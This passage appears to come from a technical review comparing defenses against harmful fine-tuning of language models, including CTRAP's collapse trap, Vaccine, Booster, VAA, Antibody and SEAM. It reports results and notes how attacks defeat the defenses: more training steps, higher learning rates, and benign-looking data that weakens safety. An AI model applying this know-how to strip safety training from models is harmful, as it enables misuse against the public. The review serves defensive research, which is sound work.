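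The experiment shows that fine-tuning makes the models harmful again, but not whether they relearn the harmful knowledge or RepNoise and NPO had only hidden it. The harmful score would rise in much the same way in either case. This may not matter much for CTRAP's design, since a model that can no longer form sentences is useless to an attacker, whatever harmful knowledge it retains.

#### The collapse loss and the trap

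A language model works by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). CTRAP defines collapse as a state in which the model predicts one fixed token, whatever the context. Call this token c. The collapse loss is

C(w) = average of −log p(c | all preceding text)

where the average runs over all positions in the responses of a general conversation dataset. In the published examples, c is the word "error". If the model gives "error" a probability of 1% at some position, that position contributes −log 0.01, or about 4.6. At a probability of 90%, it contributes about 0.1. A low collapse loss therefore means a broken model.

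During alignment, the provider minimizes

L_align(w) + λ × C(w − α × g_h)

where g_h is the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and α is a step size. Each training step computes g_h, works out where the weights would land after one step of harmful training, and measures the collapse loss at that point. The optimizer then changes the actual weights w so that the harmful step would bring the model closer to collapse. Booster simulates the same kind of step, but it trains the model to resist learning from it.

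The first term keeps the model working in the meantime. The alignment data contain 5,000 safe answers to harmful prompts and 5,000 ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset. CTRAP also uses those conversations to compute the collapse loss. The model learns to answer a conversation normally with its current weights, but to answer it with "error" if its weights move in the harmful direction.

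Yi and colleagues then tracked the collapse loss during fine-tuning. It fell on harmful data, fell more slowly on mixed data, and stayed stable on benign data. The 2025 preprint reported that the loss rose on harmful data, which would have meant the opposite of collapse. The version published at the ACL conference in 2026 corrects this.

#### Results

The table gives harmful scores for Gemma2-9B after fine-tuning on nothing but harmful examples.

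| Harmful examples | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT baseline | 7.1 | 22.6 | 43.8 | 58.2 | 65.5 | 39.4 |
| Vaccine | 4.3 | 19.4 | 36.9 | 50.4 | 58.0 | 33.8 |
| Booster | 4.0 | 16.4 | 47.1 | 60.8 | 66.9 | 39.0 |
| RepNoise | 10.0 | 21.2 | 39.7 | 52.6 | 62.6 | 37.2 |
| NPO | 1.2 | 13.9 | 33.9 | 50.1 | 61.0 | 32.0 |
| CTRAP | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 11.3 | 5.2 |

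With 500 examples, CTRAP is 54 points below the baseline, a gap too large to plausibly be noise. Every other defense is within about eight points of the baseline.

When SST2 data contained 5% to 25% harmful examples, Gemma averaged 2.1 with CTRAP and 10.2 with Booster, the best rival. It averaged 16.2 with no defense and 23.3 with Vaccine, so Vaccine made it less safe. The preprint had printed NPO's scores in Vaccine's row, which hid this result.

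CTRAP did about as well on Qwen2-7B, with averages of 1.5 on harmful data and 1.3 on mixed data. It was weakest on Llama2-7B, where Booster did slightly better on mixed data, at 3.1 against 3.6. On fully harmful data, CTRAP's score rose from 2.7 with 300 examples to 12.8 with 400 and 30.7 with 500, according to the detailed results in the *CTRAP* preprint.

Each of these runs made 20 passes through the data in batches of 10, so more data also meant longer training, from 600 steps for 300 examples to 1,000 steps for 500. The rise on Llama looks a lot like what Yi and colleagues saw when RepNoise and NPO wore off, but it came later. They did not train for more than 1,000 steps, so it is unclear whether the trap would eventually fail on Gemma and Qwen too.

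CTRAP has little effect on accuracy for customers with benign data. Averaged over the three models, accuracy was 93.7 on SST2 (baseline 93.0), 84.9 on AGNEWS (baseline 85.6) and 40.7 on GSM8K (baseline 40.7). On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 3.0 points on Qwen and rose by 3.1 on Gemma, but differences of that size could easily be chance with 1,000 test problems.

Alignment takes 8.18 hours instead of 2.85 because each step needs three gradient computations, and it uses 6.72 GB more memory. The extra time and memory are needed only once.

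A bigger practical concern is the step size α. Yi and colleagues varied it on Llama2-7B, using 100 harmful examples:

| Step size α | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score | 12.2 | 8.4 | 2.2 | 10.8 | 10.5 |

The baseline's score with 100 examples was 13.0, so at α = 0.01 the trap did almost nothing. Halving α from its default of 0.1 nearly quadrupled the score. Results were similarly sensitive to the weight λ, with scores between 6.0 and 12.2 at every value tested except the default. Accuracy on SST2 stayed between about 91% and 93% throughout, so a provider can't use it to detect a badly set trap. Yi and colleagues reply that one fixed setting worked on all three models and in every attack they tried. This is a fair answer for models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, but a provider with a much larger model would still have to check the setting by running harmful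 fine-tuning on that model.

They also ran two tests with unfamiliar data. In the first, the 100 harmful examples came from a different dataset from the one used to plant the trap. CTRAP's average harmful score was 2.1, while the baseline scored between 9.4 and 21.8 on the three models. In the second, an attacker used 100 examples that looked benign but were known to weaken safety. CTRAP averaged 1.67, and the baseline scored between 4.8 and 7.3. The results are encouraging, and the first compares well with Panacea, which had trouble with a new data source. But both tests used 100 examples, the amount at which CTRAP did well on every model, including Llama.

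#### Does a broken model count as a safe one?

A model that answers every question with "error error error" gets a perfect harmful score, because none of its answers are harmful. Yi and colleagues openly aim for this outcome when the customer is an attacker. In their sample answers to harmful prompts, the CTRAP model writes a few ordinary words and then repeats "error" to the end.

The moderation model normally sees the prompt and the answer together, and it sometimes treats an answer to a harmful prompt as harmful unless it is a clear refusal. Nonsense answers could then count against CTRAP, so the CTRAP paper adds a second score based on the answer alone. On fully harmful Gemma data, this score averaged 2.7 for CTRAP and 25.3 for NPO. The usual score therefore, if anything, understates how well CTRAP blocks harmful answers.

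The reply doesn't settle how to compare CTRAP with other defenses. Vaccine and Booster aim to leave the customer with a working model that refuses harmful requests, while CTRAP can get a low score by breaking the model. Neither score distinguishes a refusal from gibberish. Yi and colleagues could have measured collapse directly by testing the models on ordinary tasks after harmful fine-tuning, but their evidence for it is the falling collapse loss and the sample answers. On Llama with 500 harmful examples, the answer-only score was 23.0, so many of its answers were evidently still readable and harmful.

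#### Customers with accidentally harmful data

A company might upload 500 customer-service conversations without noticing that 25 of them contain abuse or dangerous advice. This harmful ratio, 5%, is the lowest in the mixed-data tests. With CTRAP, the company might get back either a safe model that does its job or a damaged one.

The experiments do not show whether mixed data lowers the model's accuracy on the user's task, because both versions of *CTRAP* report fine-tuning accuracy only for purely benign uploads, even in the appendix. Yi and colleagues say that mixed data activates the trap, and they cite the slow fall in collapse loss as confirmation. If they are right, the low harmful scores on mixed data may come partly from models that have begun to break down. The collapse may also be too slight at low ratios of harmful data to affect a simple task such as SST2.

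The risk may extend to customers whose data contain nothing harmful. Yi and colleagues measured how closely the gradients from several datasets align with the harmful gradient, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Harmful examples from another source scored 0.64 and SST2 scored 0.01, which explains why SST2 does not trigger the trap. The benign-looking examples from the second test scored 0.40. Yi and colleagues consider this a strength, since the trap responds to the data's effect and not its appearance. But an honest customer could upload similar examples, and the trap cannot account for intent. SST2 is also an unusually easy case because its answers are single words. Ordinary instructions and conversations would be a better test.

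An advantage of CTRAP is that its failure is visible. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning leaves task accuracy intact, whereas a collapsed model would fail the simplest check before release. The provider could then inspect the data and start again from the aligned model, though the customer would have to wait for a second run.

Yi and colleagues leave to future work the question of how accurately the trap distinguishes harmful from benign data, which matters most to a fine-tuning service and its customers. They also leave open whether further training can reverse the collapse, which matters more for openly released weights.

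## How the defenses perform across papers and in outside tests

Most of the results so far come from the people who designed the defenses. One way to check how well such results carry over is to compare an older method's scores across several papers. Vaccine and Booster are baselines in Shen's papers, and their harmful scores vary greatly from paper to paper.

| Defense | Test | SFT baseline | With the defense |
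|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | T-Vaccine paper: SST2, Llama2-7B, average for p = 0 to 0.4 | 39.49 | 27.95 |
| Vaccine | CTRAP paper: SST2 with 5% to 25% harmful data, Gemma2-9B | 16.2 | 23.3 |
| Vaccine | Panacea paper: AdvBench prompts, p = 0.1 | 17.69 | 49.62 |
| Booster | Panacea paper: default test | 45.8 | 42.3 |
| Booster | VAA paper: four tasks, Llama with 7 billion parameters, p = 0.1 | 34.51 | 34.76 |
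| Booster | CTRAP paper: SST2 with 5% to 25% harmful data, Llama2-7B | 22.7 | 3.1 |
| Booster | CTRAP paper: harmful data only, Gemma2-9B | 39.4 | 39.0 |

Vaccine lowers the harmful score by about 30% in one test but nearly triples it in another. Booster lowers the score by 86% in one test and has almost no effect in two others.

### Why the baselines disagree

The tests differ in several ways, so the table alone can't show how much each difference affects the results. Chen and colleagues trained every weight for the VAA paper, while the T-Vaccine and Panacea experiments used LoRA. The AdvBench test uses different prompts from the rest, and the models, tasks and harmful ratios also vary.

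Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, because they ran Vaccine on three models and three tasks with the same harmful ratio (p = 0.2) and averaged three runs of each. This table gives the change in harmful score relative to their SFT baseline, so a positive number means Vaccine made the model less safe.

| Model | SST2 | AGNEWS | GSM8K |
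|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | +7.9 | +5.2 | −0.3 |
| Gemma2-9B | +10.9 | +11.7 | +6.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | −4.1 | −2.3 | +3.6 |

Vaccine made Gemma2-9B less safe on all three tasks. This agrees with the CTRAP result for the same model, so that result was probably not a fluke or an experimental mistake.

The Llama result on SST2 is harder to reconcile with the T-Vaccine paper, where Vaccine helped a good deal on the same model and task. At p = 0.2, Vaccine's score is almost the same in both places, at 45.71 in the T-Vaccine paper and 44.16 here, but the score for the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) baseline drops from 71.89 to 36.29. The baseline's score depends on the alignment data and on how long and how fast the model trains. In the *Pharmacist* experiments, changing the alignment dataset alone more than halved the baseline's harmful score. A large gain over SFT therefore doesn't show whether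 the defense is strong or the baseline is poorly aligned.

The harmful ratio (p) also affects the results. On Llama-2-7B and GSM8K, Nguyen and colleagues measured 7.15 for Vaccine and 10.68 for SFT at p = 0.05, but 29.33 for Vaccine and 27.85 for SFT at p = 0.25. Vaccine's lead also shrank as the ratio rose in Huang and colleagues' original experiment.

Booster did better in these runs and beat SFT on every model and task, so its failures elsewhere need another explanation, most likely the amount of harmful training. In *Antibody*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) raised the number of passes through the customer's data from 10 to 100, and Booster's harmful score rose steeply. A higher learning rate had the same effect. Booster simulates one small harmful step during alignment, so many large steps could be expected to overwhelm it. This would also explain why, in the CTRAP paper, it helped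 on mixed data but had no effect when all the data were harmful.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reaches a compatible conclusion from its own experiments, where a defense's success depended on both the model's architecture and how well aligned the model was beforehand. The survey lists defenses that work across configurations as an open problem.

A defense's score in its own paper is weak evidence that the protection will last, because the designers choose the model, the baseline and the length of the attack, and usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. These choices can skew results without any bad faith. CTRAP, for example, did well at its default step size but much worse at half that value, so anyone who ran it as a baseline on a new model without retuning could easily get a poor result.

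### Longer training and other settings

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues raised the problem of durability in 2024 by testing RepNoise and TAR, the rival defense in the T-Vaccine experiments. According to Zloczower and colleagues, changes as small as a new random seed, a different learning-rate schedule or another prompt template overturned conclusions from the original evaluations. A review by Stephen Casper and colleagues, cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that designers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but the best defenses withstood only several hundred when other researchers attacked them.

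#### VAA and CTRAP

VAA and CTRAP were among the six defenses that Zloczower and colleagues tested. They trained each model for three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, so it processed 27,000 in all. The heaviest test in the CTRAP paper used 20 passes through 500 examples, or 10,000 in all, with far less variety.

The harmfulness scores come from StrongREJECT, which rates each answer from 0 to 1 according to whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is. The average score rose by 0.372 between release and the end of training. Every defense, including VAA and CTRAP, failed on Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, where all the defended models finished with scores within 0.013 of the undefended model's.

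VAA was also the only defense that kept harmfulness low throughout on Zephyr-7B-β, one of the four models. This is outside support for the method. CTRAP may have been at a disadvantage because the researchers used the last checkpoint of its alignment run, whereas they chose VAA's settings with a validation test that weighed harmfulness against capability.

Their explanation for the general decline is that every defense contains a limited model of the attacker. T-Vaccine and VAA both belong to a family that minimizes roughly

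max over δ in Δ of L_align(w + δ)

where Δ is the set of perturbations the defense prepares for. For T-Vaccine these are shifts in the outputs of selected layers, and for VAA they are shifts in the weights. CTRAP instead prepares for the point that the weights would reach after one simulated harmful step. Once real training has carried the model beyond that set or that step, nothing in the objective constrains what happens next.

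This is a good reason not to expect lasting protection, but it does not prove that protection must fail. A model could remain safe well outside the region it was trained for, just as ordinary networks often handle inputs unlike their training data. VAA's result on Zephyr may be an example.

#### T-Vaccine

Hossain and colleagues benchmarked T-Vaccine and six other alignment-stage defenses, using the default settings from each defense's original paper. For each attack, they tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%.

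On the two Llama-3-8B models, T-Vaccine and one other defense lowered the MMLU-Pro score from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09 before any attack. That is about what random guessing would score, since most questions on the test have ten options. The average StrongREJECT score after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70, compared with 0.85 for the undefended chat model, so T-Vaccine seems to have badly damaged the models without making them safe.

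Part of the damage may be superficial. TAR also lost a lot of accuracy in this benchmark, and Hossain and colleagues traced eight percentage points of its loss to answers in the wrong format. A harmfulness score from such a weak model is hard to interpret, because answers can sound compliant and specific without being very useful.

By contrast, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, ran T-Vaccine on Llama2-7B and found the model's general ability intact before the attack. Liu and colleagues also mainly used Llama2-7B, so T-Vaccine's default settings may transfer badly to newer models. Hossain and colleagues did not retune T-Vaccine, but they did retune Booster against a weak attack with 2% harmful data and at most 64 steps. The tuned version lowered the score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Against a full-strength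 attack, the score was at least 0.82 in every case, with or without tuning.

The speed measurements agree more closely. Alignment with T-Vaccine took 18% longer than with Vaccine in Wang, Zhu and Wang's comparison, and 21% longer in the *Pharmacist* experiments.

*HarmRLVR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that T-Vaccine gave less protection against harmful training by reinforcement learning than against supervised training.

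#### Drift and small perturbations

T-Vaccine builds on Vaccine's idea that harmful embedding drift causes the loss of safety. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by training a model on harmful data while limiting its drift. Drift stayed at about 35 between steps 120 and 480, but the harmful score rose from 12 to 59. Training on a benign task caused more drift than this. In a similar test on the weights, the harmful score rose from 8 to 73 while the distance from the original weights barely changed.

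The size of a change is evidently a poor measure of its danger. This weakens the case for drift as the explanation and fits the earlier finding that lowering the alignment loss did not always lower the harmful score. It is less damaging to T-Vaccine as a method, because T-Vaccine trains the model to tolerate drift, whereas Lu and colleagues limited the drift directly.

Their main comparison is closer to what a fine-tuning service would do. When Llama3.1-8B was fine-tuned for 20 passes over data that was 10% harmful, the average harmful score was 70.7 for SFT, 62.5 for Vaccine and 62.3 for Booster. They argue that a service needs fairly long training to reach good accuracy on the customer's task. If so, a provider can't make up for a short-lived defense just by stopping training early.

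#### What outside researchers have not tested

None of these studies includes Panacea in its main comparisons. One reason is that Hossain and colleagues and Zloczower and colleagues focus on openly released weights, where nobody can make an attacker apply a repair after fine-tuning. Panacea is therefore irrelevant to their question, but the evidence for it still comes from its designers' own experiments.

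The four papers and the outside tests of defenses described here all used models of at most 9 billion parameters. Hossain and colleagues attacked two larger models that had no added defense. Harmful fine-tuning brought Qwen3-32B to a StrongREJECT score of 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its 8-billion-parameter version. Size alone evidently gives no protection, but these runs don't show whether T-Vaccine, VAA or CTRAP would work better or worse on larger models.

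### Newer defenses

#### Antibody

Antibody, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, acts both before and during the customer's fine-tuning. The alignment stage looks for weights at which a small harmful step would hardly lower the harmful loss, much as Booster does. During fine-tuning, Antibody then gives each of the customer's examples a score

r = log [ p(uploaded answer | prompt) / p(refusal | prompt) ]

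and converts the scores in each batch into weights that add up to 1. An aligned model should consider a refusal more likely than a harmful answer, so harmful examples get low scores and contribute little to the update. If a batch contains two examples with scores of 2 and −1, and the conversion uses a temperature of 1, their weights are about 0.95 and 0.05.

On Llama-2-7B, Antibody's average harmful score over four tasks was 7.04, compared with 19.04 for Booster, 33.57 for SFT and 40.86 for Vaccine. Antibody did worst on AlpacaEval, where its harmful score was 24.18, compared with 11.44 for Lisa, an older defense from Huang's group that also acts during fine-tuning.

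Nguyen and colleagues also added Antibody's parts one at a time on GSM8K. The first part of the alignment stage lowered the score from 23.94 to 13.02, still worse than Booster's 9.06. Weighting the customer's examples lowered it to 4.44, and extra refusal training during alignment lowered it to 1.24. Much of Antibody's advantage thus comes from controlling the customer's fine-tuning, which T-Vaccine, VAA and CTRAP don't attempt. Like Panacea, the complete method suits only a provider that keeps the weights.

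The main experiments do not include any of Shen's four defenses. The Antibody and CTRAP papers both tested Booster on Llama with SST2, but it scored 14.31 in the Antibody paper and 3.1 in the CTRAP paper. Comparing Antibody with CTRAP through Booster would therefore mostly reflect the difference between the two setups.

The same group's later defense, BECON, acts only during alignment and can be used for open-weight models. When the training data was purely harmful, its score rose from 1.00 after five passes to 27.47 after 20 and 50.21 after 50. Its developers, Nguyen and colleagues, say it slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

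#### SEAM and CTRAP

Like CTRAP, SEAM, the defense in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, aims to make harmful training ruin the model. CTRAP prepares the model to collapse after one simulated harmful step, while SEAM makes the gradients of harmful and benign data point in opposite directions.

Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful data and g_b the gradient on benign data. A harmful training step of size η moves the weights from w to w − η × g_a, and the benign loss becomes approximately

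L_b(w − η × g_a) ≈ L_b(w) − η × (g_a · g_b)

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative and the benign loss rises. For example, with gradients of length 1, a cosine similarity of −0.5 and a step size of 0.1, the loss rises by 0.05. SEAM therefore adds the cosine similarity to its training loss. It also trains the model to refuse harmful requests and raises the loss on harmful answers, so that an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model.

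Wang and colleagues measured general ability after the attack, using the average score on four standard tests. The CTRAP experiments did not include this measurement. The table gives results for training on categories of harm that SEAM had not used. The harmful score here is the average of a classifier's outputs, not the share of answers it flags.

| Learning rate of the attack | 0.00002 | 0.00005 | 0.00008 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
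|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score, no defense | 27.1 | 78.5 | 79.2 | 79.6 | 77.5 |
| Harmful score, SEAM | 11.7 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| General ability, SEAM | 49.7 | 47.7 | 37.3 | 33.7 | 26.6 |

SEAM's general ability was 50.9 before the attack, so the strongest attack did break the model. Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmful score exceeds 10 and its general ability exceeds 30. By that standard, the weakest attack in this table narrowly succeeded. A weak attack may be harder for a self-destructing model to defend against, because it can teach some harmful behavior without triggering the collapse.

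The CTRAP paper left open what happens to a customer who accidentally uploads some harmful data. Wang and colleagues' test on mixed data bears on this question. At p = 0.2, SEAM's harmful score was 9.5, against 76.6 without a defense, and its general ability was 50.8, almost the same as before. This suggests that a trap need not degrade such a customer's model, at least when it works as SEAM does. It doesn't show whether the same is true of CTRAP, which Wang and colleagues discuss as concurrent work but did not test. They did test T-Vaccine, and SEAM had the lowest harmful score of all the defenses in that comparison.

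### Safer answers and more refusals

SEAM's separate measure of ability helps distinguish a safe model from a broken one. A similar distinction matters for working models, because an answer can be harmless without being a refusal. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) combined Vaccine and Booster in one alignment procedure and measured harmlessness and refusal separately. After alignment, every model refused all ten test prompts. The researchers then trained each model on 500 harmful examples.

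| | Moderation score (lower is safer) | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine and Booster combined | 0.315 | 20% |
| Vaccine alone | 0.411 | 30% |
| Booster alone | 0.401 | 50% |

The combined method produced the safest content according to OpenAI's moderation tool but refused least often. A provider that looked only at the moderation score would choose the combined method, but one that wanted its model to openly refuse harmful requests would choose Booster.

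The evidence for this ranking is very weak. With ten prompts, the gap between 20% and 50% is three answers, and Akram and colleagues report that it is not statistically significant. When they repeated the combined run with identical settings, the refusal rate was 40%. The difference between the two measures matters more for Shen's defenses than the ranking does, because the harmful score used in all four papers does not count refusals separately.
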